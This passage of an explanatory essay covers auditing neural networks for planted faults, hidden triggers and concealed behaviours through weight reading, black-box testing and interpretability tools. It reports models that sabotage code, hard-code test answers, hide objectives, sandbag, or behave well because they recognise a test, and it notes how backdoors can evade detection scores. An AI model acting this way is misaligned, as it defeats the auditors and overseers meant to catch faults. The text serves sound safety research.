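The cord rule compares the request's dose limit for the spinal cord with the floor, the lowest dose the patient's anatomy allows. Both are in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. If the floor is 45 Gy and the limit is 43 Gy, the limit is 2 Gy below the floor, so a physicist should see the request. The networks received each dose with 50 subtracted and the result divided by 10, so 45 became −0.5 and 43 became −0.7.

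Suppose a unit in the first layer has a weight of 2 on the floor, a weight of −2 on the limit and a bias of −0.54. A unit in these networks passed on its sum if the sum was positive, and otherwise passed on 0. For this request the sum is

(2 × −0.5) + (−2 × −0.7) − 0.54 = −0.14,

so the unit passes on nothing, and the rest of the network has no sign from this unit that anything is wrong.

The 50s cancel when the unit subtracts one dose from the other, leaving 2 × shortfall ÷ 10 − 0.54, which is zero at a shortfall of 2.7 Gy. Any unit of this kind with weight *w* on the floor, −*w* on the limit and bias *b* has its switching point at a shortfall of −10*b*/*w*. The switching point must be close to zero for the network to follow the protocol, and setting the bias to 0 makes it exactly zero.

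| Shortfall | Sum with bias −0.54 | Sum with bias 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gy | −0.34 (off) | 0.2 (on) |
| 2 Gy | −0.14 (off) | 0.4 (on) |
| 3 Gy | 0.06 (on) | 0.6 (on) |

The weights in this example are invented, but the switching point is realistic. In the three networks that applied the cord rule late, the earliest unit of this kind switched on at a shortfall of 2.5 to 2.7 Gy. In every other network that had such a unit, it switched on at 0.03 Gy or less. Opus 5.5 did this calculation in all three flawed networks, reported a shift of about 3 Gy each time, and repaired each network by changing one to three biases.

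The same kind of reading showed that the trained invoice unit let through new suppliers' invoices between $2,000 and $4,000. Here the reader first had to find the right unit among 16, but then needed only one weight and one bias.

### Finding the fault

Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks. It was right about all 12 that ignored a rule, all three with the late threshold, and one of the three with a trigger.

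It could have guessed some of these, because the jaw rule is the most complicated of the four and an obvious place for a mistake. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore gave it the same instructions three times without the weights. Each time it picked the jaw rule but wrongly predicted that the network would send too many requests to the physicist. With the weights, it named the correct rule in all nine networks that ignored one of the other three, and it got the direction of the jaw errors right, so it was getting some information from the weights.

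Much simpler methods would have found nearly as much in the weights. A network that ignores a rule tends to have weak weights on the inputs that only this rule uses, a little like a card column with no wires attached. Nusrat and Nusrat wrote a short calculation that picks out the rule with the weakest weights on its own inputs. It was correct for all 20 networks that ignored a rule, including four from the pilot and four larger ones. But it picks out a rule even in a healthy network, and it was no use for finding the late thresholds or the triggers. The formula for the switching point did find the late thresholds. The two researchers chose both calculations knowing which flaws to expect, whereas Opus 5.5 had to work out for itself what to check.

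Plain testing did better than any of this. The protocol is exact enough to write as a program, so Nusrat and Nusrat ran every network on about 400,000 requests and counted its disagreements with the program. Testing all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds.

| Networks | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Ignored rule or late threshold | 10,523 to 76,876 |
| Hidden trigger | 354 to 473 |
| Healthy | 0 to 3 |

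A 407 would need about 44 hours to read 400,000 cards. Running that many tests matters most for the triggers, which caused an error in only about one request in a thousand. If only one request in a million set off a trigger, 400,000 random requests would still miss it about two times in three, so modern testing speed limits the problem of item 5793 to rarer triggers but does not remove it.

Even a small test found most of the flaws. In this version, Opus 5.5 could not see the weights but could try up to 150 requests of its own on each network. It found the flaw in all five of the networks it tested with an ignored rule or a late threshold, and in one of the three with a trigger. This took two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights often took more than 15. There was little reason to read the weights just to learn whether a network like this had a fault.

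### Repairs of three numbers

Reading was more useful for repair. Opus 5.5 fixed all 16 networks whose flaw it had found, changing between 1 and 53 of the 433 numbers, with a median of 3. In the tests, 14 of the 16 repairs left every correct decision correct. The other two spoiled 2 and 18 correct decisions, all by unnecessarily sending the physicist requests close to the cord threshold.

The usual way to repair a network is to train it further on correctly labelled examples. This took about three seconds per network and fixed all 18, including the three with triggers, without anyone having to know what was wrong. But it changed at least 432 of the 433 numbers, which is too many for anyone to work out what each change is for, as a physicist can with three.

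A small change to the weights can have a large effect on decisions. In one of the trigger networks, Opus 5.5 ran out of time, wrongly blamed the jaw rule and changed a single number. The trigger remained, and 1,181 requests that had correctly gone to the physicist no longer did. Such effects are much harder to foresee from a weight file than from a panel, so even a one-number repair needs a full test.

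Some repairs also depended on the arithmetic of the computer that ran them. Opus 5.5 wrote weights as large as 20 million to make units act as hard switches. Many systems save time by running networks in a 16-bit format, which can't hold a number larger than 65,504. When Nusrat and Nusrat ran the repaired networks in this format, two of the three jaw repairs in the main experiment produced an undefined score for every request. An undefined score isn't positive, so every request went to automated planning, including all those that needed a physicist. An auditor therefore has to approve the number format as well as the weights.

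### Saying that nothing is wrong

Before a hospital uses a network, somebody has to be willing to say that it has no serious fault. Opus 5.5 was poor at clearing healthy networks. It read five and cleared two without pressure, one after 16 minutes and the other after 38. Nusrat and Nusrat cut the third audit short and demanded an answer, and Opus 5.5 replied that the network followed the protocol but called this "a tentative reading". When they did the same with the fourth, it gave a false alarm, and its two-number edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth, although they tried the audit twice.

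Size can't be the whole explanation, since a 407 panel can hold more than these 433 numbers. How the parts connect seems more important. An auditor can clear counter 6D without tracing the rest of the panel, but in these networks every unit takes input from the entire previous layer and the score depends on the whole second layer, so the reader can't set any part aside.

The units also switch on and off from one request to the next. With 32 units there are about 4.3 billion combinations of on and off, and within each the score is a different weighted sum of the inputs. Most of these combinations can never occur, but a reader has to work out which. An auditor can find a fault by coming across one combination where the network goes wrong, but clearing the network means covering every combination. Nusrat and Nusrat similarly suggest that clearing a network and finding a trigger, unlike finding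 the other flaws, can't be done one unit at a time.

Knowing the network's plan also helps. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Opus 5.5 an empty network of the same size and asked it to write the weights from the protocol. It did this twice, in four and six minutes, and both networks handled all 190,778 test requests correctly. These runs used a higher effort setting, so the comparison is a little loose, but writing a correct network seems to have been easier for the model than recognising a trained one.

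The figure of two out of five may be too low, because Opus 5.5 might have cleared more networks with more time and fewer interruptions. A safety filter in the software interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, but only one of the 23 audits of networks with an ignored rule or a late threshold. One of the two clearances also used more text than any audit in the first round was allowed.

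However, the four pilot networks with a broken jaw rule also had a second fault, which Nusrat and Nusrat had not planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, these networks still sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Opus 5.5 found the jaw fault in all four networks but did not mention the second fault in any of them. An auditor who stopped after repairing the jaw fault would have approved a network that still failed one of the four rules.

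### What a suspicion score is worth

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to inspect the weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. They trained it on around 4,400 of these networks. Many had harmless oddities, such as units that never switched on or unusually large weights, but none had a hidden trigger.

The researchers then gave the model 100 new networks, half with a trigger and half without. It answered 13 questions about each, such as whether one path through the network was unusually strong, and a program combined the answers into a suspicion score. At a threshold that flagged 20 per cent of the clean networks, the score flagged 94 per cent of the networks with a trigger. This is a good result for a model that had never seen a trigger before.

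Its value to an auditor depends on how common triggers are. Suppose one network in a hundred has a trigger and an auditor scores 10,000 networks.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 networks with a trigger | 94 | 6 |
| 9,900 clean networks | 1,980 | 7,920 |

Of the 2,074 networks that raise an alarm, 94 have a trigger, which is fewer than one in twenty. The score would be useful for deciding which networks to examine first, but it would not be enough to reject one. The six networks that have a trigger but raise no alarm are also a problem if somebody has a reason to plant triggers, because that person can try several versions and keep the one that raises no alarm.

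These figures come from the easiest kind of trigger in the study. Given one clean network and one with such a trigger, the score ranked them correctly 93 per cent of the time. For a mixture of four kinds, it was right 81 per cent of the time. The best hand-made statistic did as well as the model on one kind but fell to 45 per cent on another, which is worse than chance. Kabra and colleagues' model stayed between 74 and 89 per cent on all four, so it was the safer choice for an auditor who doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect.

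But a high score does not identify the trigger. Kabra and colleagues write that their model detects statistical traces that usually accompany a trigger, rather than the mechanism itself. When those traces are faint, the score can be badly wrong. One network with a trigger scored −56.5, slightly less suspicious than the −55.5 of a typical clean network.

An earlier stage of the same project suggests that a language model can read weights but struggles to do much arithmetic with them at once. Kabra and colleagues first tried to teach their model to predict a small network's output from its weights. When it had to calculate a whole block in one go, its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent, a score it had learned to reach by ignoring the weights in that block. When the researchers broke the calculation into single multiplications and used ordinary code to combine the results, accuracy rose to 99 per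 cent.

### Reading or calculating?

The same question applies to Opus 5.5, which had to do all its arithmetic without a calculator, and to the report by Takehi and colleagues that started this line of work. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, listed the report's experiments in a table and pointed out that they used different techniques. GPT-6 Astra named the games from the raw weights alone, but it wrote Python programs when it repaired a language model.

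In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) separated the two. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict which patients would die within a month. Most of the networks had ten laboratory values among their inputs, with neutral names so that medical knowledge would not help. In some simulations, the risk rose once one laboratory value passed 6. In others it rose only when two values were both high, and in the rest the laboratory values made no difference. Astra had to explain what each network calculated and write a simple model that did the same. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if Astra's model had it in the right direction and at least half as strong as in the network.

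| Weights in the network | Recovered without tools | Recovered with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | – | 12 of 12 |

Without tools, Astra ran into trouble when networks had a few thousand weights. It wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned, so it worked out how the network behaved around one average patient and assumed the same held for everyone else. With a tool for running short Python programs, it succeeded in all 39 runs.

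In 12 of those 39 runs, the calculator did not contain the weights, so Astra could only enter made-up patients and see what the network predicted. It recovered the relationship in all 12, about as accurately as in the other 27. Liu and Yang found no measurable benefit from access to the weights for this task. A hospital could do the same audit on a product whose maker refuses to hand over the weights.

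In a test closer to a real audit, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that were missing many deaths of women farmers over 65, as could happen if families take dying patients home. The network underestimated the risk for this group, which made up about 4 per cent of patients. With the calculator, Astra identified the group in all six runs, and having the weights again made no difference. A script that searched the predictions found the group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. But Liu and Yang knew what sort of group to look for when they wrote the script, and an auditor normally wouldn't.

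Liu and Yang asked Astra to find groups whose predicted risk was higher or lower than their other characteristics implied, or to repair such an error. It declined 17 of 21 times, often because nobody had specified the correct risk, so there was nothing to measure a distortion against. This is a fair objection, which an auditor would call a missing specification. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling Astra to choose and name a sensible reference itself, and it declined none of the next 24 tasks. The audits worked well after that, but Astra was now supplying part of the specification it audited against.

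Astra also raised no false alarm in 21 runs with the calculator on networks without a planted relationship. This looks encouraging, but the test was much easier than the one Nusrat and Nusrat used for their healthy networks. Astra would have raised a false alarm only by reporting a strong effect in one of the places where Liu and Yang had planted effects in other networks. In the same runs, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per network. All were real but small irregularities left over from training, and Astra described their size correctly. A doctor would have to judge whether any of them mattered, just as only the wholesaler could say whether leaving out item 5793 was theft or bookkeeping.

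Liu and Yang conclude that an audit's success depends on how much calculation and testing the auditor can do, not on whether the weights are visible. The evidence is strong for the faults they studied. But those faults changed the predictions for many patients, and the networks had at most 20 inputs, so a few thousand well-chosen questions could find the faults. Liu and Yang did not test a hidden trigger. They also write that black-box testing did worse than weight reading in Nusrat and Nusrat's experiment, but the results hardly support this. Both methods found every ignored rule and late threshold they were given, and each found one trigger out of three.

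### The layout without the rules

All the networks so far had inputs with names, or at least inputs whose effects an auditor could test one by one. Goworek and colleagues studied what happens when an auditor knows less. They first repeated an experiment in which Astra and Opus 5.5 had to identify which of several familiar video games a network had learned to play. Both models were right 12 times out of 12, and both performed at chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

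An auditor can learn a lot about these networks from their first layer. Each input stands for one kind of object at one place on the board, and inputs that never mattered in training keep small weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted the first layer as an image with three lines of Python. The paddle in Breakout appears as a stripe along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to recognise. So a person with a plotting program can do much of what the language models did.

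Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games to find out whether Astra could read more than the layout. In one, Whac-A-Mole, moles appear in nine holes and the player must walk to a mole and then stand still to hit it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network that had trained for less time used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was not just recalling what Whac-A-Mole looks like. But it wrongly described stepping on a mole as the way to catch it, and standing still as the move the player avoids.

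In the second game the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra worked out that the player had to move down past moving dangers to a target on the bottom row, but did not notice that the dangers came from the target. It called the game Frogger. The third game was a shooting gallery in which the "up" and "down" controls fire shots. In one run out of three, Astra reasoned that a player who never leaves the middle row must be using those controls for something else, and correctly guessed what. This was good reasoning, though Astra gave the answer only 64 per cent confidence and missed it in the other two runs.

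Astra missed the part an auditor would mostly want to know, which is what the network will do when a mole appears. An auditor can't work that out from the moles' locations alone.

Ahmed found a more serious version of this problem in networks that classify images. One network sorted satellite photographs into six kinds of land cover with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Opus 5.5, reading its roughly 125,000 parameters without tools, correctly identified a feature that responded to dark green and favoured output 4, which was trees. But Opus 5.5 thought the network classified photographs of animals, so it labelled output 4 a frog. It gave the animal classes 70 per cent confidence. For another network that had barely begun training on the same photographs, it guessed kinds of scenery with 3 per cent confidence and got four of the six classes right. An auditor could not use these confidence figures to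 decide which explanation to believe.

### Picking out a poisoned language model

Goworek and colleagues also tried auditing small language models with 190 million parameters each. They made pairs in which one model was clean and the other wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra had to identify the bad one. It could open the weight files as text but could not run any code.

When the bad examples had been part of the training data from the start, Astra chose the correct model in all 10 runs, each time for the same mistaken reason. A few rare tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, had weights that looked trained in one model and untouched in the other, and Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger. The gibberish contained random tokens from the whole vocabulary, including rare ones, so these signs of training probably came from what the model wrote, not from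 the keyword that set it off.

When the bad examples came in a short extra round of training at the end, Astra was right 7 times out of 10. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in six. Astra's usual explanation, that the model had learned to stop writing early, was wrong.

Goworek and colleagues then tested Astra on pairs of adapters, small files of weights that change how a language model behaves. In each pair, one adapter gave the model a harmless personality, such as a gloomy robot, and the other made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Someone guessing would do that well only about once in a hundred attempts. When the bad adapter misbehaved only after a keyword, Astra did no better than chance. It never identified a keyword or described what any of the bad models or adapters did.

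Identifying the bad model could help a purchaser who has two candidates and a warning that one of them is bad. Most auditors are worse off because they have only one model, no clean version to compare it with, and no assurance that there is anything to find. Astra's best result depended on such a comparison, because the rare tokens looked suspicious only next to a model in which they were untouched.

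An auditor can sometimes compare a model with a trusted original, because many companies adapt a published model instead of training their own. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation that uses this comparison and can often identify part of the trigger from tens of thousands of candidates without running the suspect model. An auditor learns a great deal by finding a trigger this way, but finding none doesn't clear the model, because an attacker who knows about the calculation can defeat it.

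## How much of a large language model can auditors read?

Interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by its internal workings. In large language models, researchers mostly study activity, the numbers that units pass on while the model processes a particular text, because nobody can make sense of billions of weights one at a time. An auditor could have done something similar with a 407 by fixing a lamp to every wire and watching which ones lit up as a card went through. The lamps would have shown how the machine handled the cards in that deck, but not how it would handle a credit if the deck contained none.

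A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. The layers between them have units that work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a score for every token that could come next.

### Concepts as directions

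A single number in such a list rarely stands for anything a person would recognise, but a combination of them often does. In the invoice network with the mixed units P and Q, for example, neither unit alone stands for "new", but (P + Q)/2 does, and (P − Q)/2 stands for "foreign". If a supplier is both new and foreign, P is 2 and Q is 0, so both combinations equal 1, as they should. Researchers call such a combination a direction, because P and Q can be used as coordinates on a map where "new" lies one way and "foreign" another.

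Language models are harder to read because they record more concepts than they have units. Suppose the invoice network also adds 2 to P when an invoice is overdue. Then P = 2 and Q = 0 could mean a new foreign supplier or an overdue invoice from an established domestic supplier. Researchers usually assume that few concepts are active at once. Here that assumption favours "overdue", which is one concept instead of two, so an auditor who relied on it would mistake new foreign suppliers' invoices for overdue ones.

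In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) relied on the same assumption to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce what the model's units add to the lists, and penalised it for using many of its own parts, which they called features, at once. The largest version had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token, and its error was about 22 per cent.

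Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text where it is active, which can mislead them. Ameisen and colleagues checked some labels by running the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that one feature responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, not to every sum that ends in 5 as they had thought, so it would not respond to 7 + 8. By contrast, the 407's designers labelled its hubs.

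### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas or has only memorised the answer.

They recorded which features were active on the prompt and worked backwards from "Austin", much as an auditor traces a total back from the printing positions. Each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. A contribution is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection. The inputs to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might look like this, using invented numbers.

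| Input | Activity | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Name a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error | – | – | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

The error is whatever the features fail to reproduce. The researchers add it back so that the sum is correct, but it has no label and no inputs of its own, so an auditor can't trace the computation back past it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the parts with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and errors, and loses about 20 per cent of the explanation. A person then groups related features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the simplified graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and paths from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also had a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine reasoning with memory.

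This graph describes the second network, which may work differently from the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the model itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" ones from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". An auditor could check a reading of a panel the same way, by moving a wire and seeing whether the expected column of the printout changes.

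### Where the trail stops

No single figure measures how much of a model this method explains. The first three results below come from a small 18-layer research model, and the last comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The second network chooses the same next token as the model | 50% |
| Input to important features that comes from other features, in a representative graph | 80% |
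| Influence on the answer that traces all the way back to the prompt, in the same graph | 61% |
| Prompts that gave the researchers satisfying insight | About 25% |

The 50 per cent figure is a little low because the test left out tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. The third figure is lower than the second because the gaps compound with each step. If features supply 80 per cent of the input at every step, they explain 64 per cent of a two-step path and 51 per cent of a three-step path. Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful examples show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

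The method also takes attention as given. When someone asks the model which year the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it answers B. The graph links this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced attention in a similar case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1 per cent when they added a statement that the user intended harm. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. The added statement acts rather like the hole in column 80 that moves a selector. But Goel and colleagues already knew the statement's effect on the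 answers, and used the model's internals to explain it.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although the model sometimes gives an answer only because something has suppressed a feature. Similarly, the on-order counter in the 402's stock report adds a card when all five selectors stay at rest, so an auditor who looked only for relays that moved would not find the cause. The auditor could still trace the resting contacts on the panel, but in the language model would have to guess which of millions of inactive features mattered.

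The errors can also make up most of the activity on an input. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused. The second network had learned from more ordinary text, so almost everything active on the scrambled words was error, and nobody could trace the refusal back to them. This failure matters to auditors because a hidden trigger is also likely to be an unusual input.

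### Words the model could say next

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a newer method, which needs no second network, to look for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They called the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

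Gurnee and colleagues calculated how strongly each number in a layer's list affects the final score for each word in the model's vocabulary, averaged over 1,000 prompts. For example, if raising one number by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another, the effects per unit are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. The averages for each word form a direction, and a program reads a layer by comparing its activity with all these directions and printing the words that match best.

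Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens partway through, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

The part of the model that auditors can read accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activity at any layer, and readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. The basic method also covers only concepts that the model can write as a single token.

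However, a small share of the activity can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they tried to change its choice. They split the activity for each concept into a readable part, typically 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. When the researchers removed the readable activity, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in passages, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

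An auditor would want to know which of these two parts produces a given behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, and named Victor Hugo when they asked for an author who wrote in it. But it continued the passage in Spanish when they asked it to carry on. A harmful behaviour that, like this continuation, doesn't use the readable part might not show up in the lens.

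The method has still produced useful warnings. In one test model, which Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests, even when the answers looked unremarkable. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive but did not, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the directions for those words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. So its good result had depended partly on recognising the test, and an auditor who saw only the answers would have given it too much credit.

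### Models with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models that should be easier to read, rather than looking for better ways to read ordinary ones. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and gradually fell, reaching about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

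The models learned to continue Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set standard. The part that remained was the circuit for that task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

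One circuit, with nine connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. An attention head, a part that retrieves information from earlier tokens, finds the opening mark and copies that number forward. The model then writes the matching mark.

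Nine connections are enough to explain how the model closes a quotation, and a circuit that size is easily small enough to read, since the wholesaler's invoices took 30 wires. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the other 32 can affect what these components do with other text. An auditor who wanted to show that these components do nothing else would have to account for all 41.

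Reading another circuit revealed a fault. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It decides by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, rather than by counting them. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed too. Like the six-wheel counter, the circuit worked up to a limit that someone could find by reading it.

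Gao and colleagues needed about a day's work for each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they had chosen these circuits because they looked simple. Sparse models take a lot of compute to train and run for what they can do, and the researchers do not expect them to match the best ordinary models. The researchers also had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of working weights. They tried training a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an ordinary one, but their results are preliminary.

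Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how many individual weights in weight-sparse transformers have a simple explanation. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 rules describing those places. One rule might be that the weight matters after verbs of speaking. They then tested the best rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent.

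| Model | Working weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text | 0.4% |

The sparse models do much better, although most of their working weights remain unexplained. In the model trained on code, about 99,000 of every 100,000 weights are zero and do nothing. Of the remaining 1,000, about 150 have a reliable rule and 850 do not. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, whereas the wiring table for the invoice job also gives each wire's purpose.

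### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditing methods by training a fault into a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In another exercise that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors with only black-box access could not pick out models that deliberately underperformed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent as the auditor, because human auditors have to be available and cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

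Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained each behaviour in with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to teach the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

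The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always talk to the model under investigation, and in most versions of the test it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool, which came to 896 audits per tool.

| Tool, in addition to conversation | Successful audits |
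|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Changing activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table uses the model's internals. For the three most successful tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and collected the responses. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it often didn't write them. In two thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue raw text, it never used that option.

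The best internal tools did somewhat better than conversation alone, but none did as well as the best black-box tools. On the easiest group of models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

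Despite these averages, the tools had some clear successes. One planted behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, expressed only in discussions of particular laws. In one group of models, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using conversation alone, and in 8 when it could also see a list of active features. With a tool that describes the model's internal activity in ordinary language, it found the behaviour in 14. But with two of the black-box tools, which don't examine the model's internals, it found the behaviour in 15.

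The internal tools did not help auditors find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The imaginary users kept introducing themselves as Anthropic staff, so the auditor knew which kind of user to pretend to be.

Auditors sometimes missed a fault even when a tool showed evidence of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into its code. The internal tool showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other tools produced false leads. When the researchers changed a model's activity to encourage honesty, the model often produced confessions to faults it didn't have.

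The comparison may be unfair to internal tools, because three of the five read the model's activity on 50 general prompts chosen without knowing the hidden behaviour. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of particular laws, that activity may show little sign of it. To see it clearly, an auditor has to find the right input first, which is also the main difficulty with black-box testing. On the IBM 407, an auditor can trace counter 6D and find the circuit that leaves out item 5793 without needing a card for that item.

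The test was also easier than a real audit in some ways. The auditor knew there was a behaviour to find, and all 56 models had one, so the results don't show how often the auditor would have flagged a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues had also planted each behaviour with a short round of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. But a stronger AI auditor would probably use the tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

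### Better tools and more readers

Auditors can reasonably expect to read more of these models in future. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens within about three months, mainly by discarding noisy measurements, and the new version showed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. Outsiders can do some of this work too, because Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone trace models with public weights.

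AI agents could take over much of the labour. A person who spent one minute on each of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 30 million features, without stopping, would need 57 years, but thousands of agents could divide up the work. Goworek and colleagues point out that the Jacobian lens produces more text about a model's workings than the model itself writes, and argue that agents could help inspect that text even without superhuman skill. However, their own agents never worked out what a poisoned model did.

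Auditors may also increasingly need to examine a model's internals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour from their text alone. After an incident, investigators also want to know why the model acted as it did, and its answers may not show this.

But Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. These decisions suggest that auditors should not plan on having a full explanation soon, though they do not show that one is impossible.

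A partial explanation can be enough to find a fault, as it was with the brackets, but it is much weaker evidence that no fault exists. The circuit that hides item 5793 uses 15 wires, or 1.3 per cent of the 1,118 on a full panel, so an auditor could read 98 per cent of the panel and still miss all 15. In a language model, the unexplained share is far larger, and nobody knows how much of it a harmful behaviour would require.

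More readers alone would not solve this. Agents can label features faster than people can, but an error in a graph has no label for them to find. The second network would need to make smaller errors. Each graph also covers only one prompt, because Ameisen and colleagues found that the general connections between features, which apply to every prompt, were mostly too hard to understand.

Once auditors have accounted for every wire at counter 6D's hubs, they know they have read all of that counter's wiring, whatever cards arrive. Tracing 1,000 prompts through a language model gives them no comparable way to know what the next prompt will activate.

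## What can be proved about a trained network?

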